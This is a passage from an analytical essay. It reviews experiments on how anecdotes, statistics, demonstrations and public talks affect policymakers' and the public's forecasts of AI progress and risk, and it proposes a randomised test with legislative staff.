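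A larger study found that officials care far more about the size of an effect than about how it was measured. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of imaginary programmes, each described in a table of up to 15 randomly varied facts. A programme with a large effect was 28 percentage points more likely to be recommended than one with no effect. Testing the programme in a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Raising the number of people in the programme's study from 20 to 5,000 added 3.2 points.

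The employees even judged studies with large effects to be more rigorous, although Spohn and colleagues had assigned the effects and the methods independently of each other. The methods included a before-and-after comparison, and the employees found a large effect equally believable whichever method had produced it. Someone with these habits would take a 72-fold improvement in AI's attacks on Firefox as a sign that the test was sound, and would be unlikely to ask whether both models had faced the same bugs.

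Wording also affected recommendations. Programmes with large effects were more than 10 percentage points more likely to be recommended when the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. The success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46%, which a briefer can truthfully describe as a rise of 23 percentage points or of 100%. The 100% figure would probably get more attention.

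Most participants in the study by Spohn and colleagues were ordinary staff. Only 2.5% were elected, and only 0.7% of the people emailed took part. Their indifference to sample size also seems to conflict with the behavior of the Brazilian officials, who paid more for large studies. One likely reason is that the Brazilians saw only each study's size and location, while the Americans had to find the sample size among a dozen other rows. Officials may use a number only when little else is shown with it.

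Policymakers can give as much weight to who recommends a programme as to its measured effect. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) found that policymakers would accept an estimated effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. That difference is larger than the whole effect of most programmes. ControlAI's adviser may therefore be right to credit the famous names on its statement at least as much as any demonstration.

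### Does adding the statistic help?

An obvious remedy is to present the anecdote and the statistic together, so that the audience can see how typical the case is. Line, Jaramillo and colleagues tested this with members of the public in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (2024). Participants read about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections had worked for 87.3% of 1,000 people with chronic headaches. Some also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial who had no side effects but whose headaches continued after the injection.

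Jamie's case should have made no difference, because the trial's 12.7% failure rate already included it. But people who read about Jamie thought the treatment was less effective than people who saw only the statistic did. Adding the story of a second patient, whose headaches had improved, didn't reliably reverse this effect.

Line and colleagues then tried a chart with 1,539 people. It showed 100 little figures in two colours, one for patients who would benefit and one for those who wouldn't, and for readers of Jamie's story it circled one figure to show where Jamie belonged. The chart did make people more confident in the treatment. But the story lowered their confidence by about as much with the chart as without it. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the story reduced belief in the treatment by 1.49 and the chart increased it by 1.02, so the chart made up for roughly two-thirds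 of the story's effect. (An earlier conference paper, Jaramillo, Horne and Goldwater (2019), *The impact of anecdotal information on medical decision-making*, reports the same three experiments, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.)

People might have used Jamie's story only because they assumed the researchers had a reason for mentioning it. Line and colleagues reply that people would then have used a success story too, but adding one to the statistic had no effect. This reply isn't quite convincing, because when a treatment works for 87.3% of patients, a success is expected and a failure is surprising. Bardhi and Bobkova's measure of rarity gives the failure a score of 2.6 and the success 0.4. People may react to surprising cases in general, which is sensible when the case is new information but a mistake when the statistic already includes it.

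The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a tool summarises 99% of emails correctly, but a senator is annoyed by one bad summary. The 99% figure already accounts for that failure, so the senator should judge the tool's reliability by the figure alone. The experiments with Jamie suggest that telling the senator the figure would help, but that the bad summary would still have some influence. An impressive success by a system that usually fails could influence people in a similar way, although Line and colleagues tested only a failure against a high success rate.

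Choosing representative anecdotes may work better than trying to counteract a misleading one. *Making decisions in a complex information environment* describes an experiment by Fagerlin and colleagues, who gave two groups identical statistics on how well treatments worked but different mixes of patients' stories. The groups chose different treatments. If people judge by counting stories, a briefer could present successes and failures in their true proportions, with nine failed phone calls for every successful one if the system fails that often. Few briefers would volunteer to do this, and a 45-minute briefing leaves little time for ten phone calls.

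The numbers can also be presented better. Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of a study's precision when they saw its number of participants instead of the equivalent confidence interval. Telling a committee "five successes in 50 calls" is therefore probably better than giving it a success rate with a margin of error, and it also shows the number of attempts.

The largest improvement came from teaching officials to judge evidence for themselves. In *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics*, deputy ministers in Pakistan who had studied statistical methods for finding causes were twice as likely as others to choose a policy backed by a randomised trial. They were willing to spend four times as much public money on commissioning such trials, and half as much on studies that could show only correlations. Six months later, they still rated quantitative analysis as more important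 than they would have without the training. The training used a book with a video for each chapter, which is much more material than a briefing about AI can cover.

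## What is known about AI examples and people's forecasts

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published randomised experiment in which researchers showed policymakers selected examples of AI and then asked how fast they expected AI to improve. Nobody knows, therefore, how much a cloned voice or a hacking demonstration changes a lawmaker's forecast. Briefers have met hundreds of lawmakers, including those at the 140 introductory meetings described in ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, but the briefers had no comparison group.

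*Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026), a registered randomised online experiment on beliefs about technological progress and people's decisions about learning, may help a little. It was due to finish in September 2026, but the public registration omits the design to keep it from participants, and doesn't mention policymakers. Another registered study, *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (2025), surveys policymakers in Italy but asks what role they want AI to play in their work.

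*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports the closest completed experiment. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the US one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control message only described the organisation that sent it. Legislators who were sent a story clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar at a 30% higher rate than those sent the control message. Expert information had about the same effect.

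Schiff and Schiff's experiment showed AI anecdotes to randomly chosen legislators, including the story of Williams's arrest, which is an example of AI failure. Schiff and Schiff call the stories at least as persuasive as expert information, but the experiment measured clicks, and a legislator can click on a story without being persuaded by it. Some of the other stories concerned competition with China, which isn't an example of what AI can do.

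Other researchers have collected officials' forecasts without showing them any examples. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Of those surveyed, 63% expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence by 2032, and 80% by 2035. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected artificial general intelligence around 2050. The security practitioners may expect faster progress than AI experts do, or they may have had a less capable system in mind, since LEAP's definition was demanding.

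Some examples of AI capability came from news events. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili points out that the survey opened just after the launch of Mythos and closed just before the attack on Hugging Face became public. Repeating the survey now would show whether forecasts have changed, but not which event caused the change.

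The same difficulty affects surveys of experts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers' median date for human-level AI was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a 2023 one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and may have contributed to the 13-year shift, but researchers also give substantially different dates when the question is worded differently. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the share of its experts who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. Their beliefs clearly changed, but a survey can't separate the effect of one vivid success from that of the other things they read.

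### Telling people when AI will arrive

If an example changes forecasts by making rapid progress seem likely, telling people that progress will be rapid should change them too. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 US adults in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's.

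*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) found that people who read about AI's rapid development expected automation slightly sooner. According to the abstract, the study's three messages together increased worry about technological unemployment. They did not affect support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, and messages with shorter timelines generally had no more effect than those with longer ones.

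Oddly, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the group with no date. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than 2026. The result could also be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. With groups that size, a gap of less than five or six percentage points isn't statistically significant on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. One group can pass that threshold and another narrowly miss it without any real difference between them.

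The 2026 date also may not have surprised some participants. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that the median American forecast for artificial general intelligence was only two years away. Yet the public participants on the LEAP panel didn't expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time until 2037. It is hard to see how both could be settled opinions. Most people probably work out a forecast only when asked, which makes it difficult to measure how an example changes their forecasts.

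Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space or likelihood. The theory has since done badly in a much larger test. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* randomly assigned 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions to versions of four earlier experiments. For distance in time, the original effect was 0.92 standard deviations, while the new estimate was between almost zero and 0.16. This makes it less surprising that bringing the date closer had so little effect.

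The experiment shows that a bare forecast of rapid progress has little effect on the public. A vivid example might have more, since a demonstration is much more engaging than a written date.

### A talk at Harvard

Hearing a case argued well in person for about an hour seems to change some people's minds, though not necessarily about the pace of AI progress. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at a public event at Harvard. He gave a talk of about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential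 Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That sounds like a bigger change than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
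|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern makes sense, because someone who already knows an argument learns little from hearing it again. But only two of the experts changed their answers, so the last row is very weak evidence that experts become less worried. People also rated their familiarity only after the talk, so someone whose mind had just changed might have decided that they had known very little beforehand.

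The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with that title, and their median estimate before Soares spoke was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Only 89 of the roughly 180 people at the event could be matched across both surveys, and another 40 answered only the first. If those 40 didn't change their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey was about four points, not six.

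There was no control group either. Some of the audience may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who wanted them to, even though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, but their design can't separate it from the effect of the arguments. (Both of them were also on stage.)

Even a perfect version of this experiment wouldn't measure how fast people expect AI to improve. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that anyone ever builds superhuman AI, and a 62.5% chance of catastrophe if they do, for an overall risk of 50%. If a talk convinces this person that such an AI would be harder to control, the second figure might rise to 87.5% and the overall risk to 70%, with no change in when they expect superhuman AI. Because the question had no deadline, a person could also start expecting superhuman AI 20 years sooner without changing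 their estimate of the risk.

A less polished study found a much smaller effect. In informal online polls, two researchers asked Americans for the probability of a similar catastrophe, showed them one of eleven short arguments and asked again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, a gap that would arise by chance roughly one time in 15. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round of 40 people, which included counterarguments, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

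The poll included, as a control, an argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the least effective at raising respondents' estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but they rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. People's ratings of how compelling a presentation is may therefore be a poor guide to whether it changed their forecasts, and so may a legislator's praise for a demonstration.

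The researchers hadn't checked their analysis carefully, and the poll's results depended on whether people answered with a slider, buttons or a text box. One participant found an argument quite compelling and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero. As a reader pointed out, the arguments contained no concrete examples, so the poll can't show how an example would have affected people's estimates.

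### Trying AI instead of hearing about it

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. They encouraged about half, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments, and answering questions about a complex text. The others did the tasks without it.

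The ChatGPT users were no more likely than the others to expect to lose their jobs to technology within five years. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a serious threat or to want the government to limit it. The vast majority had found ChatGPT useful, so they weren't dismissing it.

The jobs question is the closest these experiments come to a forecast after first-hand experience, because it specifies a five-year period. However, it asks about jobs rather than the pace of AI progress. Someone who learns that AI writes good emails may expect their job to become more pleasant without expecting their career to be shorter. One session with one version of ChatGPT also gave participants no strong reason to change their view of the pace of AI progress.

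Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Among people without a degree, 6% of the control group and 14% of ChatGPT users feared losing their job to someone better with technology. Among graduates, the shares were 11% and 8%, a difference that could be chance. Haslberger and colleagues compared several subgroups, so a few such results were likely to appear by chance. But if the differences are real, a demonstration might alarm one member of a committee and reassure another, and a survey of the whole committee would show no effect.

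In a field experiment that began in February 2023, researchers hired more than 1,500 American online workers and told each one that either an algorithm or a staff member had decided whether they deserved a $3 task or a $1 task. The choice was actually random, and everyone did the same work, rating the tone of eight expert comments. The comments were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion. Several days later, the researchers asked the workers in a seemingly unrelated survey whether governments should let algorithms make decisions such as where to send police patrols.

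Working for an algorithm did not change these opinions, even among people it had supposedly turned down, although they were less satisfied with their assignments and put in less effort. Reading positive comments raised support by 12 points for letting algorithms decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and reading negative ones lowered it by 8. Sceptics also became more favourable after reading positive comments. The comments had little effect on opinions about using algorithms for decisions about punishing individuals, such as parole.

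This is mildly encouraging, because the workers didn't treat one annoying encounter as evidence about algorithms in government, and they did learn from what experts had written. But a rejection by a hiring algorithm was easy to ignore because it shows almost nothing about what AI can do, and a lawmaker would find it harder to ignore a perfect AI copy of their own voice.

More policymakers now have firsthand experience with AI. In Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. It is unclear whether using AI changes their forecasts. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that AI researchers who used generative AI more often expected AI with subjective experience sooner. Frequent use may have changed their minds, but people who expect a lot from AI probably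 also use it more.

### From a hospital in Chile to a law about AI

The worry that selected examples distort AI policy therefore depends on an inference from other subjects. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Officials respond to stories.
2. The AI examples they see are selected.
3. They don't correct for the selection.
4. Judging the quality of a service resembles forecasting a rate of progress.
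5. A changed forecast changes policy.

There is decent evidence that individual stories can influence policymakers or attract their attention. In Cruz's study, Chilean politicians gave a hospital a poor rating after reading about one unhappy patient. American legislators also clicked on stories about AI. In other studies of officials, statistics often worked as well as stories or better, though this may not hold for subjects as frightening as AI risk.

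The second premise is the most likely to be true, because briefers naturally choose which examples to show. But their choices exaggerate AI's capabilities more reliably than its rate of progress.

Whether officials correct for selection is much less certain. In Enke's laboratory experiments, some participants corrected for it fully and many didn't correct at all, but they weren't politicians. Legislators often hear from lobbyists and may discount a polished demonstration more than a student would. But judging by the account of CivAI's co-founder, the congressional staff whom CivAI shocked seem to have believed what a company's lobbyists told them.

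The fourth premise is the weakest. The Chilean politicians had to rate the hospital as it was, but a forecast of AI progress also depends on what the listener thinks AI could do earlier. Suppose three legislators watch an AI complete a task that takes a person two hours. One thinks AI could do only ten-minute tasks a year ago, which implies a doubling time of 3.3 months. Another thinks it could already do one-hour tasks then, which implies 12 months. The third thinks it could already do two-hour tasks then, and so sees no progress. Their forecasts may differ mostly because of what they believed beforehand.

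An accurate example can also bring a forecast date forward without changing the expected rate of progress. Suppose a legislator believes that AI can do half-hour tasks and that the length of task it can do doubles every 4.3 months. The legislator would then expect AI to do 40-hour tasks in about 27 months. If the legislator learns that AI can already do two-hour tasks, the forecast shortens to about 19 months, even though the expected doubling time is the same. A researcher who asked only for the date might conclude that the example had made the legislator expect faster progress, when it had only corrected the starting point.

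Experiments on the public mostly count against the fifth premise. Haslberger and colleagues describe studies by Zhang in which information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk but not the policies they wanted. They also cite Gallego and colleagues, who found that such information increased support for slowing technological change, though not for compensating workers. Officials may behave differently, since the Brazilian mayors who heard about tax letters were more likely to start sending them, but those letters were cheap and uncontroversial. Among the national security practitioners who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. The survey's foreword criticizes the gap between their judgment and what their institutions do.

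If each premise had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold only 33% of the time. Examples can still affect policy without changing anyone's forecast. A senator might support a ban on superintelligence because voters found the story of an escaped AI agent terrifying, even if the senator has no view on how quickly AI is improving.

Researchers could test the third and fourth premises by randomly assigning legislative staff to see either a successful phone call by an AI system or the same call along with the number of failed attempts. Both groups would then estimate what AI could do a year ago and forecast METR's time horizon a year from now. Officials can take part in this kind of experiment. Economists have already asked US state officials who run college savings accounts to predict the outcome of a trial, given them incentives to answer honestly, and then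 revealed the real result at random.

The sample would have to be fairly large. With 111 people split into two groups, a difference of less than about 19 percentage points could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 800 people, well under half the number of policymakers and staff in the survey that Axios reported. Comparing the forecasts with METR's results a year later would show whether seeing the example had made them more or less accurate.
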